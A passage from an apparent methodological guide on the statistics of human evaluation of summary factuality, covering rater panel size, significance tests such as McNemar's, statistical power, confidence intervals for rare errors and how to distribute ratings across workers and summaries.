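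In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on Mechanical Turk ratings of how similar two words are. They collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs, then repeated the process with new ratings. Agreement between the two rounds rose from 0.57 for single ratings to 0.94 for averages of 13. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the agreement for every number of ratings from 1 to 13. But it works only for averages, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions.

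Researchers can use the formula to plan a study by running a small pilot, estimating ρ and solving for K. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which language models make drawings, set a target reliability of 0.75 and first had people rate 30 drawings. A pilot that small gives only a rough estimate of ρ, so the researchers based the panel size on the low end of its plausible range, which required 12 raters. At their best estimate of ρ for creativity ratings, 12 raters would exceed the target, with a reliability of 0.85. A factuality pilot would need to be larger, since 30 summaries may contain only two or three errors.

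### The ceiling that the formula doesn't show

As K grows, the formula's result approaches 1, which means that two very large panels would agree with each other. Both could still be wrong, since workers can share the same mistakes. The formula attributes everything their ratings have in common to the summary, including those mistakes.

Suppose 20% of summaries contain an error. Half of the errors are obvious, and each worker catches them 80% of the time. The other half are hidden, such as an invented date in a subordinate clause, and each worker catches them only 10% of the time. Workers also flag 5% of sound summaries. In a very large panel, about 10% of workers flag a summary with a hidden error and 5% flag a sound one, so the two look almost the same.

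| Panel size | Reliability | Correlation of the panel's average with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Researchers could not tell from the ratings alone that workers were making the same mistakes. A single rating has a ρ of 0.44, which is respectable for this kind of task. Shared mistakes may partly explain why Falke and colleagues' curve levelled off at 0.74 rather than closer to 1, although mistakes by the two laboratory annotators would have the same effect.

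### Where small panels came from

Many studies used three workers, although three are often too few. They surely did so partly because of cost, and probably partly because of the success of an early experiment, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). Later papers on crowdsourcing often cite it as evidence that a handful of untrained workers can do the job of an expert. Its best-known result is that an average of four Mechanical Turk workers matched one expert.

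That result comes from a task very unlike checking a summary. Workers read 100 short news headlines and rated each for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers averaged the ratings of different numbers of workers and correlated the averages with those of a group of experts to find how many workers it took to match a single expert. The average over all seven scales was four workers. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear.

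Snow and colleagues also asked workers whether one short text followed from another, as "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". This task is much closer to judging factuality, and Hovy and colleagues later used its 800 text pairs to test MACE. The majority of ten workers was right about 90% of the time. That was close to expert performance but didn't quite match it, since experts in earlier studies had agreed with each other on 91% of the pairs in one part of the collection and 96% in another. However, the texts were far shorter than a news article, and about half of the pairs were true entailments, so workers didn't face the tedium of looking for rare errors.

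Small panels remained common. Iskender and colleagues cite a survey of 304 papers on text generation in which the median number of evaluators was three, among papers that reported it. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022), three annotators judged 4,190 summary sentences, and the researchers averaged their scores. With summaries of up to 15 sentences, tripling the panel would have been expensive.

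### Adding workers only where the first ones disagree

A study can save money by having, say, three workers rate each summary and adding two more only when the first three disagree. Under majority voting, this gives the same verdicts as using five workers every time, because two more votes can't overturn three that agree. If 10% of summaries are faulty, and each worker catches 60% of errors and falsely flags 5% of sound summaries, the first three disagree on about 20% of summaries, so the study needs an average of 3.4 ratings per summary instead of five.

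Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, developed a more flexible rule. After each new answer, the software compares the number of votes on the two sides. It stops when the lead is at least

C√t − εt

where t is the number of votes so far. A larger C buys more accuracy for more money, while a larger ε makes the software give up sooner on questions that divide the crowd. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, for example, the required lead after three votes is 2.9, so three identical answers are enough. After one dissenting vote, the software would continue until it had at least five votes against one. On Snow and colleagues' text pairs, the rule needed about six votes on average to match the accuracy of ten.

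Abraham and colleagues also examined 250,000 answers from an internal Microsoft crowdsourcing platform. The weakest group of workers had an error rate only four percentage points above that of the best group on the easiest tasks, but 50 points above it on the hardest. The choice of the next worker therefore matters a good deal when a panel is split. In simulations, the rule worked better when it gave more weight to workers with good records.

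Disagreement among workers is a useful warning that the majority label may be wrong. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert checked 120 items that several workers had labelled. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of all the items and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous.

For factual errors, however, workers may agree because they all missed the same error. If each worker has a 10% chance of catching an error, the first three workers will all miss it 73% of the time, and an adaptive scheme will stop there. Abraham and colleagues' rule doesn't prevent this, because they define the correct answer as the one workers are most likely to give. They also assume that workers answer independently.

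Adaptive panels also distort averages. In the scheme with three workers and two reserves, the extra votes go only to summaries that have already received a flag, and they usually lower the share of workers who flagged the summary. If each worker flags 5% of sound summaries, the average share of flags per sound summary would be 3.3%. Researchers can avoid this by averaging only the first three ratings of every summary.

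### Labelling one summary and scoring a system

The number of workers needed per summary depends mainly on what the ratings are for. Someone building a collection of labelled errors needs the right answer for each summary, but comparing systems A and B requires only the average over 100 summaries, where many of the individual workers' mistakes cancel out.

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* shows how much these two standards can differ. Three workers rated each summary's factual consistency on a five-point scale. The summaries came from four systems and covered 100 articles from each of two collections. On the BBC articles, alpha was only 0.22, so a single summary's rating was unreliable. But when the researchers split the ratings in half and calculated the systems' scores from each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of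 0.93.

On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the same design gave an alpha of 0.04 and a split-half reliability of 0.46. The four systems' average ratings were all between 3.86 and 4.02, compared with 2.79 to 3.43 on the BBC articles, and noise can easily hide such small differences. When workers instead picked the best and worst of the four summaries, the split-half reliability on the CNN and Daily Mail articles rose to 0.88 without adding workers. A correlation over four systems is unstable, but the contrast between judging summaries and judging systems holds in both collections.

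The workers from the adaptive example, who catch 60% of errors and falsely flag 5% of sound summaries, show why. Three such workers voting by majority miss 35% of the errors and nine miss 27%, so neither panel is good enough on its own for labelling individual summaries. If 10% of summaries are faulty, the standard error of a system's average flagged share over 100 summaries is 3.1 percentage points with one worker per summary, 2.2 with three and 1.9 with nine. Adding more workers can't reduce it below about 1.7, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of articles. Three workers per summary are therefore a reasonable choice for scoring a system, if the researchers average the ratings. Labelling individual summaries requires closer to nine, plus expert checks for errors that the whole panel misses.

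A factuality study has no reason to adopt the far larger panels, of 25 or 100 workers, that some recent studies recommend. Their simulations used ratings of matters such as how toxic a comment is, where people legitimately differ, and measured how closely a model's answers matched the spread of human opinion. A factuality study doesn't need to reproduce that spread. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated comparisons between two models and found that, on one common measure, even 1,000 test items needed at least 25 raters each. It treated every rating as independent of the rater's other ratings. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took raters' habits into account, the best panel size rose from 9 to 20 on one data set and from 40 to 100 on another.

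## How many summaries are needed to tell two systems apart?

Only a larger test sample reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of articles. The required sample size depends on the gap between the systems and on how often they fail on the same articles.

### How far a score can be from the truth

If a share p of a system's N summaries is judged faulty, the standard error of that share is

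√(p(1 − p)/N)

In the running example, A had 12 faulty summaries out of 100 and B had 18. The standard errors are 3.2 percentage points for A and 3.8 for B.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual method, the normal interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. It gives 6% to 18% for A's error rate and 10% to 26% for B's.

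When two systems summarize separate samples of articles, the squared standard error of the gap between them is the sum of their squared standard errors. The six-point gap has a standard error of √(3.2² + 3.8²) = 5.0 points, and its interval runs from −4 to 16 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and two equally good systems would produce a gap this large fairly often.

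### Comparing the systems article by article

Systems A and B summarized the same 100 articles, and a long, crowded story may have caused errors in both summaries. An article on which both systems succeed or both fail doesn't show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant articles, those on which exactly one system errs. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call it the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items.

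If the systems are equally good, each discordant article is as likely to count against A as against B. The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on Yiddish, treats these articles as tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. When there are many discordant articles, researchers can instead calculate

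(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of articles on which only A and only B err. Equally good systems exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the overlap between the two systems' errors:

| Both err | Only A errs | Only B errs | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 18 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |

A scores 88% and B scores 82% in every row, but the difference is significant only in the last row. Readers who see only the two scores can't run the test, so researchers should also publish the number of discordant articles in each direction or, better, the individual verdicts.

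McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no verdict on each summary. If researchers average the ratings instead, they can subtract B's average from A's on each article. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N, where N is the number of articles. Both methods assume that the articles are independent observations. When a few workers each rate many summaries, their ratings can violate that assumption and cause false positives.

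### Three summarizers and a reranker

Falke and colleagues compared three systems, using 100 summaries from each. The share of incorrect summaries was 8% for a pointer-generator model, which can copy words from the article, 26% for a hybrid model and 25% for a "bottom-up" model. The researchers didn't publish a significance test or the overlap between the systems' errors.

The pointer-generator model's lead is still clear. If all three systems summarized the same articles, the evidence for its lead over the hybrid model is weakest when the two never failed on the same article. The articles on which only one of them failed would then split 8 to 26, which gives a p-value of 0.003, and any overlap would make it smaller. The same calculation for the bottom-up model gives 0.005. Comparing three systems takes three tests, which raises the risk of a false positive, but both results pass even the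 strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The size of the lead is less certain. Calculated without using the pairing, the interval for the 18-point gap with the hybrid model runs from 8 to 28 points.

The other two systems, with 26 and 25 errors, are indistinguishable. The exact p-value is 1 regardless of how many articles both systems got wrong, because the two counts of discordant articles always differ by one. The systems could still differ in quality, since the unpaired interval runs from an 11-point advantage for the hybrid model to a 13-point advantage for the bottom-up model.

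Falke and colleagues also tried to reduce the hybrid model's errors. They had it generate 100 candidate summaries of each article, then used ESIM, a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, to choose the candidate that the article seemed to support best. The error rate rose from 26% to 29%. They concluded that a slight improvement on their validation data, a separate set of articles for trying out methods, did not carry over to the test articles.

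But there was little evidence of an improvement in the first place. On the validation data, ESIM replaced a faulty summary with a sound one for 23 articles and did the reverse for 20 (p = 0.76). On the test articles, it improved 11 summaries and worsened 14 (p = 0.69). Both results are consistent with reranking having no effect on factuality, but the test result is also consistent with anything from a 7-point improvement to a 13-point deterioration.

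A different reranker, based on the language model BERT, looked more promising. It improved 25 of the validation summaries and worsened 10 (p = 0.017). That p-value somewhat overstates the evidence because this was the best of five rerankers, but it was also the one most worth testing on new articles. Falke and colleagues didn't have the model available when they ran the final test.

### Choosing the sample size in advance

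Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the smallest gap that a study can detect with that power:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(d/N)

Here d is the share of discordant items, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. In one of that study's comparisons, the discordant items split 18 to 17 between the two methods, out of 200 questions about videos, so only gaps of 8.3 points or more were reliably detectable. For Falke and colleagues' reranking test, with 25 discordant articles out of 100, the smallest reliably detectable gap is 14 points. A smaller gap can still turn out significant, but the chance is below 80%.

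Turning the formula around gives the number of articles needed to detect a gap Δ:

N ≈ 7.85 × d/Δ²

When the systems summarize separate samples, the number of summaries needed per system is

N ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/Δ²

Suppose the true error rates are 10% and 15%. With separate samples, the study needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680 summaries per system. If both systems summarize the same articles, and exactly one system makes an error on 15% of them, the study needs 7.85 × 0.15/0.0025, or about 470 articles. With two summaries per article and three workers per summary, that's 2,820 ratings. At the $0.20 per rating that Falke and colleagues paid, plus Amazon's fee, they would have cost about $680, compared with $144 for the running example.

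The benefit of pairing depends on how much the systems' errors overlap. If the systems err independently, exactly one of them errs on 22% of articles, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of summaries needed. If B errs wherever A does, exactly one errs on only 5% of articles, and about 160 articles are enough. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two designs on 40 pairs of scores from a public leaderboard of language models. The unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions. Pairing may help less with summarizers, because a rare slip probably depends less on the article than a wrong answer does on the question. A small pilot can roughly estimate the overlap.

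Adjusting the output of an unpaired sample-size calculator is risky. With three of the five common formulas and tools that Kotawala tried, multiplying the result by one minus the correlation between the systems gives about half the correct sample size.

The gap matters most, because the formulas divide by its square:

| True error rates | Separate samples: summaries per system | Same articles, exactly one system errs on 15% |
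|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 120 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 470 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 2,500 | 1,900 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 11,800 |

If the gap between two systems is half as large, detecting it takes roughly four times as many summaries. This applies to the gap that appears in the ratings, so if workers' mistakes shrink a true gap of ten points to five, the study needs several times as many summaries.

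Before collecting ratings, researchers should set Δ to the smallest difference that would matter to them. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed difference, because the result gives no information beyond the p-value.

### What typical studies could detect

Few studies were nearly this large. Card and colleagues surveyed human evaluations in papers from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. In 41 papers, they found 117 comparisons that used a rating scale to compare a new system with the best existing one. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 or fewer items and only 18% used more than 200. The most common choice was three ratings per item, at 57%, and 34% of the experiments didn't report the number.

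Card and colleagues simulated such studies to find out what differences they could detect. They took realistic values for the variation between items and between workers from several large collections of ratings, used them to generate artificial studies, and counted how many gave a significant result. With the variation typical of most collections, three workers and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when ratings varied less, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more workers per item.

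These simulations used rating scales, but the results for yes-or-no verdicts are hardly more encouraging. With 100 articles, the smallest reliably detectable gap is 11 points if the two systems get different verdicts on 15% of articles, and 14 points if they do on 25%. Bražinskas and colleagues' study of 300 articles was larger than most and found a gap of three points, but treated as an unpaired comparison, it could reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more.

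In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) estimated statistical power from real ratings of summaries. Their collection, RoSE, includes 12 systems' summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. They broke each reference summary into short facts, and Mechanical Turk workers marked which facts appeared in each system's summary. The researchers then repeatedly drew random samples of articles, tested every pair of systems on each sample, and counted how often the difference was significant.

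Liu and colleagues measured the difference between systems by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference summary's words that a system's summary contains, and assumed that every pair of systems really differed. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 0.2 with 100 articles and 0.5 with 500. Samples of 50 to 100 articles, the usual size in recent work, reached a power of 0.8 only for differences above five points.

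RoSE measures content coverage, so a summary can score well while containing an invented date. Systems are probably harder to compare on factuality, because a factuality verdict is all or nothing and tends to vary more from article to article than a coverage score, which can take many values between 0 and 1. If two systems' error rates differ by 1.5 percentage points and exactly one system makes an error on 15% of articles, the power to detect this difference is about 0.07 with 100 articles and 0.14 with 500.

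### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

A significant result from a small study usually overstates the difference between the systems, so reaching significance despite the small sample doesn't make the result especially convincing.

If the true error rates are again 10% and 15%, researchers who compare the systems on 100 articles have roughly a one-in-five chance of a significant result. If 15 articles are discordant, the exact test requires a split of at least 12 to 3, which is a gap of nine points. Any significant result would therefore overstate the true gap of five points.

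Card and colleagues work through a similar case, in which two models agree on 90% of 500 test items and one is truly 2 points better. A study of this size has a power of about 0.25, and its significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 0.8 and the average exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

When the true difference is very small, a significant result can favor the wrong system. If two systems' error rates differ by one percentage point, and only one of the two summaries has an error on 15 of 100 articles, nearly a quarter of the significant results will favor the worse system.

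If journals and conferences prefer significant results, these exaggerations accumulate in the literature, and small studies should report larger differences than big ones. Card and colleagues found a slight tendency in this direction in their survey, but it could be due to chance.

### When errors are rare

The normal interval fails when workers find no errors. If all 100 of a system's summaries pass, p and its standard error are both 0, so the interval is 0% to 0%. But a system with a 3% error rate has a 5% chance of producing 100 summaries without an error, so the true rate could still be about 3%. More generally, if workers find no errors in N summaries, the true rate could be as high as about 3/N. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes 300 summaries with no errors.

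The Wilson interval avoids this problem. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method instead considers every possible true rate, calculates the standard error that would go with it, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. *CogniLoad* (2025), a test of reasoning in language models, writes out the formula, which in the present notation is

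[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. It leaves out a true rate only if that rate would give a result as high as the observed one, or as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

| Faulty summaries out of 100 | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
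| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 8 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| 26 | 17.4% to 34.6% | 18.4% to 35.4% | 17.7% to 35.7% |

(The upper limit of 3% for zero errors is slightly lower than the table's because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side.)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations of language models with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, averaged over accuracies from 0 to 1. It does worse near 0 and 1. If a system has a 2% error rate, a sample of 100 summaries will contain no errors 13% of the time, and the normal interval then always misses the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

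Recent error rates can be low enough for this to matter. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had three web browsers summarize the same 13,777 news articles. They used a language model, which they checked against human judgments, to compare each summary sentence with the article. On average, the article contradicted 1.8% of the sentences in a summary from Microsoft Edge, 2.4% from Perplexity Comet and 3.3% from Google Chrome.

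In a sample of 100 sentences, Edge and Comet would each have about two contradictions. Telling them apart with 80% power would take about 9,000 independent sentences from each browser, and telling Edge and Chrome apart would take about 1,700.

Judging whole summaries makes errors less rare but doesn't reduce the reading much. The summaries that Xia and colleagues examined by hand had about ten sentences each. If contradictions occurred independently, about 16% of Edge's summaries and 21% of Comet's would contain at least one. Telling the two systems apart would then take about 1,000 summaries, or roughly 10,000 sentences, from each.

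The definition of an error makes a bigger difference. Articles often neither supported nor contradicted a summary sentence, and under a strict definition of factual consistency those sentences are errors too. Counting them raises the error rates to about 12% for Edge and 17% for Comet, and reduces the number of sentences needed from each system to about 800.

Some published gaps between systems are too small for any plausible panel of human readers to detect. On the leaderboard in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), where a language model looks for unsupported claims in summaries and other texts, the top two models had error rates of 6.26% and 6.65%. With separate samples, detecting a true gap of that size would take about 62,000 outputs per model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models that write computer code refer to software packages that don't exist.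 Even with about 40,000 outputs from each of five models, three of the ten pairs of models weren't significantly different.

The same problem arises in medical studies, where more is at stake. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), clinicians who checked 12,999 sentences in machine-written clinical notes found hallucinations in 1.47%. At that rate, a sample of 100 sentences has a 23% chance of containing none. Many studies are still small. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-written and physician-written summaries of 99 emergency visits. The hallucination check in *Trial Files* (2026), which summarizes clinical trials for doctors, covered 30 summaries. Even if a check of 30 summaries found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly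 10%.

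## How should a fixed number of ratings be spread over summaries and workers?

The study of systems A and B collects 300 ratings for each system. These could be three ratings for each of 100 summaries or one rating for each of 300, and they could come from three workers or several hundred. The designs cost about the same, because every worker has to read the article before rating its summary, even if someone else has already read it. But they differ a good deal in how precisely they measure a system's score.

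### Three sources of uncertainty

As before, yᵢⱼ is 1 if worker j approves summary i and 0 if not. This rating has four parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average rating the system would get if the whole crowd rated every summary it could write. The term uᵢ is how much higher or lower than μ the average worker would rate summary i, and vⱼ is how much more lenient or strict worker j is than average. The term eᵢⱼ covers whatever is particular to this worker and this summary, such as a date the worker happened to overlook.

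The system score is the average of all NK ratings. It contains N different values of uᵢ, NK different values of eᵢⱼ, and only as many values of vⱼ as there are distinct workers, a number written J here. Averaging independent values divides their variance by how many there are. If every worker does an equal share of the work, therefore,

Var(score) = S/N + D/(NK) + W/J

where S is the variance between summaries, D is the variance from disagreement within panels, and W is the variance between workers.

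Suppose first that every rating comes from a different worker. J then equals NK, so the worker and disagreement terms have the same divisor and can be combined. Yes-or-no ratings with a mean of 0.85 have a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. If 40% of that variance comes from differences between summaries, S is 0.051 and the other 0.0765 is disagreement. With 100 summaries and three ratings each, the variance of the score is 0.051/100 + 0.0765/300 = 0.000765, and the standard error is its square root, 2.8 percentage points.

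| Summaries | Ratings of each | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 2.8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 9 | 900 | 2.4 points |
| 300 | 3 | 900 | 1.6 points |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 1.2 points |

One rating for each of 300 summaries gives a more precise score than nine ratings for each of 100, at a third of the cost. No panel size would make the score from 100 summaries as precise, because its standard error can't fall below 2.3 points.

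For any fixed total of ratings, the variance is proportional to 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of ratings per summary and ρ is the reliability of a single rating (0.4 in this example), so it is smallest when K is 1 for any positive ρ. Collecting three ratings per summary multiplies the variance by 1.8, so 300 ratings give only as precise an estimate as about 167 ratings of separate summaries. Differences between summaries are the signal the panel is meant to detect in the Spearman–Brown formula, but here they add error because the researchers want to know about the system and have only a sample of its summaries.

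One rating per summary stops being the best choice when summaries themselves are expensive. If adding a summary costs c times as much as adding a rating, the formula gives the smallest variance for a given budget at

K = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

When ρ is 0.4 and a new summary costs as much as six ratings, three ratings per summary are best. A summary of hospital records could cost that much if someone has to anonymize the records by hand. A summary of a news article costs almost nothing to produce, so the formula gives a value below 1, which in practice means collecting the minimum of one rating per summary.

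### Why the number of workers matters

Few studies have a different worker for every rating. Suppose 10% of the rating variance comes from some workers being stricter than others, and 50% from the remaining disagreement. The standard error of the score then depends heavily on how many people share the work:

| Design | 3 workers | 15 workers | 60 workers | One worker per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
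| 100 summaries, 3 ratings each | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 300 summaries, 1 rating each | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 300 summaries, 3 ratings each | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

With only three workers, tripling the number of ratings hardly helps, because the score mostly reflects how strict those three people are. The formula also assumes equal workloads. On Mechanical Turk, a few enthusiastic workers could do most of a study unless the requester stopped them. If three workers do 60 ratings each and twelve others do ten each, the 15 of them reduce the worker term only as much as 7.5 equally busy workers would. (In general, the effective number of workers is the square of the total number of ratings divided by the sum of the squared workloads.)

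Strict workers affect a comparison between A and B less, because a strict worker who rates both systems lowers both scores. But workers can also differ in which system they favor. For example, if B tends to leave out who made a claim, one worker may count this as a factual error and another may not, so the first will rate B lower relative to A. These differences affect the measured gap between the systems, and only hiring more workers averages them out. Articles that are hard for only one of the systems also affect the gap, and only adding more articles averages out their effect.

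### What summarization studies have done

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, examined how researchers had distributed their ratings. They surveyed the summarization papers published from 2017 to 2019 at the main language-processing conferences and in two journals, and found 105 that presented a new system. Only 58 of these included a new human comparison of systems. Those 58 papers reported 95 studies, eight of which evaluated faithfulness to the source.

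More than half of the studies used fewer than 50 documents. Only five collected a single rating per summary, while 57 collected between two and five. Fifty-eight studies didn't report the total number of workers. Without that number, readers can't tell whether 100 summaries with three ratings each were all rated by the same three people or by 300 people who rated one summary each. Only 26 studies described their design in full, and in almost all of those a small group rated every summary. Only six of the 49 crowdsourced studies gave a full description. About half of all the studies reported no statistical analysis, and most of the rest used a t-test or analysis of variance, both of which treat the ratings as independent.

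*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form for recording details such as the total number of evaluators, the number of outputs per system and the study's statistical power.

### Sixty workers in twenty blocks

To find out how these choices affect the results, Steen and Markert ran a study with 100 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. For each article, they took summaries from four systems plus the collection's reference summary. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and three workers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific rated all 25 summaries in each block. No one could work on more than one block, so each task had 60 workers and 1,500 ratings.

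The workers judged coherence in one task and repetition in another, on a seven-point scale. Other workers ranked the five summaries from best to worst instead. Nobody judged factual consistency, because Steen and Markert deliberately left out questions that require reading the source article, so their study doesn't measure how much workers differ when they check facts. Repetition is probably closer to factuality than coherence is, because most summaries had little or no repetition and most ratings were at the top of the scale.

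Workers agreed little about individual summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition on the seven-point scale. But when the researchers split the ratings into halves that shared no workers or articles, the system scores from the two halves had average correlations of 0.96 and 0.95.

They then compared two ways of using the same number of ratings. In a crossed design, several workers rate the same documents, as in the original blocks. In a nested design, each worker rates documents that no one else does. The researchers drew small samples of both kinds from the full data and checked how closely each sample's system scores matched those of the full study. The nested samples were always at least as good as crossed samples with the same number of ratings, and usually better.

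Simulations based on the seven-point ratings gave the same result for statistical power. With five articles per worker and between three and 60 workers, nested designs always had a better chance of detecting a difference, and their advantage was larger when there were few ratings. This agrees with an earlier theoretical result by Judd, Westfall and Kenny. The variance formula explains why. Sixty workers with five articles each can cover 100 articles three times or 300 articles once. The worker and disagreement terms are the same in both cases, but the summary term is three times as large with 100 articles.

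Statistical power would be highest if every worker rated the summaries of only one article. Steen and Markert considered this unrealistic because each new worker has to be recruited and learn the task. Giving each worker a block of a few articles is a compromise.

A study of machine translation supports the same conclusion, though its raters were professional translators. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three translators mark the errors in every system's translation of each of 181 documents, with 15 systems translating from English into German and 13 into Chinese. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often all the significant differences in one simulated study had the same direction in a second study with the same design.

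Riley and colleagues compared one rating per translation with two ratings per translation for half as many documents, keeping the total number of ratings fixed, and recommended one. They also recommended giving raters equal workloads and, most strongly, having the same rater judge all the systems' versions of a document. For summaries, the worker who rates system A's summary of an article should also rate system B's. The worker's strictness then cancels out when the systems are compared, and the worker has to read the article only once. Riley and colleagues caution that other kinds of evaluation may have different patterns of noise, so the single-rating recommendation might not apply everywhere.

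### False positives from too few workers

Using few workers also causes a problem more serious than imprecision, because ordinary significance tests don't detect it. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. They kept the differences between workers and between articles estimated from the real ratings. A simulated worker could therefore still prefer one system to another, but these preferences averaged out over the whole crowd. Each simulated study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary. They varied the number of workers from three to 300 and ran 2,000 simulations of each design.

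A test at the 5% level should declare a difference between equal systems in 5% of studies. When three workers rated everything, it did so in about 40%. This happened with the t-test and with the approximate randomization test, which assumes less about the shape of the data but still treated the ratings as independent. Even with 60 workers, the false-positive rate was about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each worker rated only one article and the researchers averaged each article's ratings before testing.

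Even small differences in workers' preferences can make a test find a significant difference between two equally good systems. Suppose that A and B are equally good and workers on average approve 85% of each system's summaries, but individual workers' preferences for one system over the other have a standard deviation of ten points. Three workers each rate both systems' summaries of 100 different articles. A test that treats the 300 pairs of ratings as independent gives a standard error of about 2.9 points for the gap between the systems. But the three workers' preferences don't average out, and they alone contribute 10/√3, or 5.8 points. The real standard error is 6.4 points, and the test finds a significant difference about 38% of the time. If 60 workers rate five articles each, the rate drops to about 7%.

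In this example, workers' preferences account for only 4% of the variance in the differences between paired ratings, so a researcher looking at individual ratings would hardly notice them. They matter because the study has 300 articles but only three workers. Collecting more ratings from the same three people would raise the false-positive rate even further, since a gap that exists only in their preferences would become more statistically significant.

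### How to analyze ratings that aren't independent

Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. One is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much workers and articles vary and takes this into account when it compares the systems. For yes-or-no ratings, if p is the probability that a particular worker approves a particular summary, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = system's quality + worker's leniency + worker's preference for that system + article's difficulty + article's extra difficulty for that system

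The first term on the right is the one the researchers want. It is a fixed effect, so the model estimates a separate value for each system. The other four are random effects, meaning that the model treats the workers and articles as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely those populations vary. The preference and extra-difficulty terms are important because a model with only leniency and general difficulty assumes that every worker would see the same gap between A and B, and this assumption caused the false positives.

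The simpler remedy is to average the ratings into numbers that are independent, then test those. In the block design, no worker or article appears in more than one block, so researchers can calculate the gap between A and B within each block and test the 20 gaps. If the gaps average six points and have a standard deviation of 18 points, the standard error is 18/√20, or 4.0 points. The average gap is then 1.5 standard errors, less than the 2.09 needed for significance with 20 blocks.

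Averaging over independent blocks works only if the researchers have planned for it. If workers can take as many tasks as they like, the articles they rate will overlap irregularly, and there may be no independent blocks to average. Steen and Markert found that averaging had about as much power as the regression when there were enough blocks.

Neither remedy can make up for a shortage of workers. If the same three people rate every summary, the whole study is a single block, which gives only one data point and so can't support a significance test. A mixed-effects model can still be fitted, but its estimate of how much workers vary rests on just three people. In simulations with 100 articles and three ratings per summary, power dropped sharply when the study had only a few workers, even with the proper analysis.

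### Studies that recommend more than ten ratings per item

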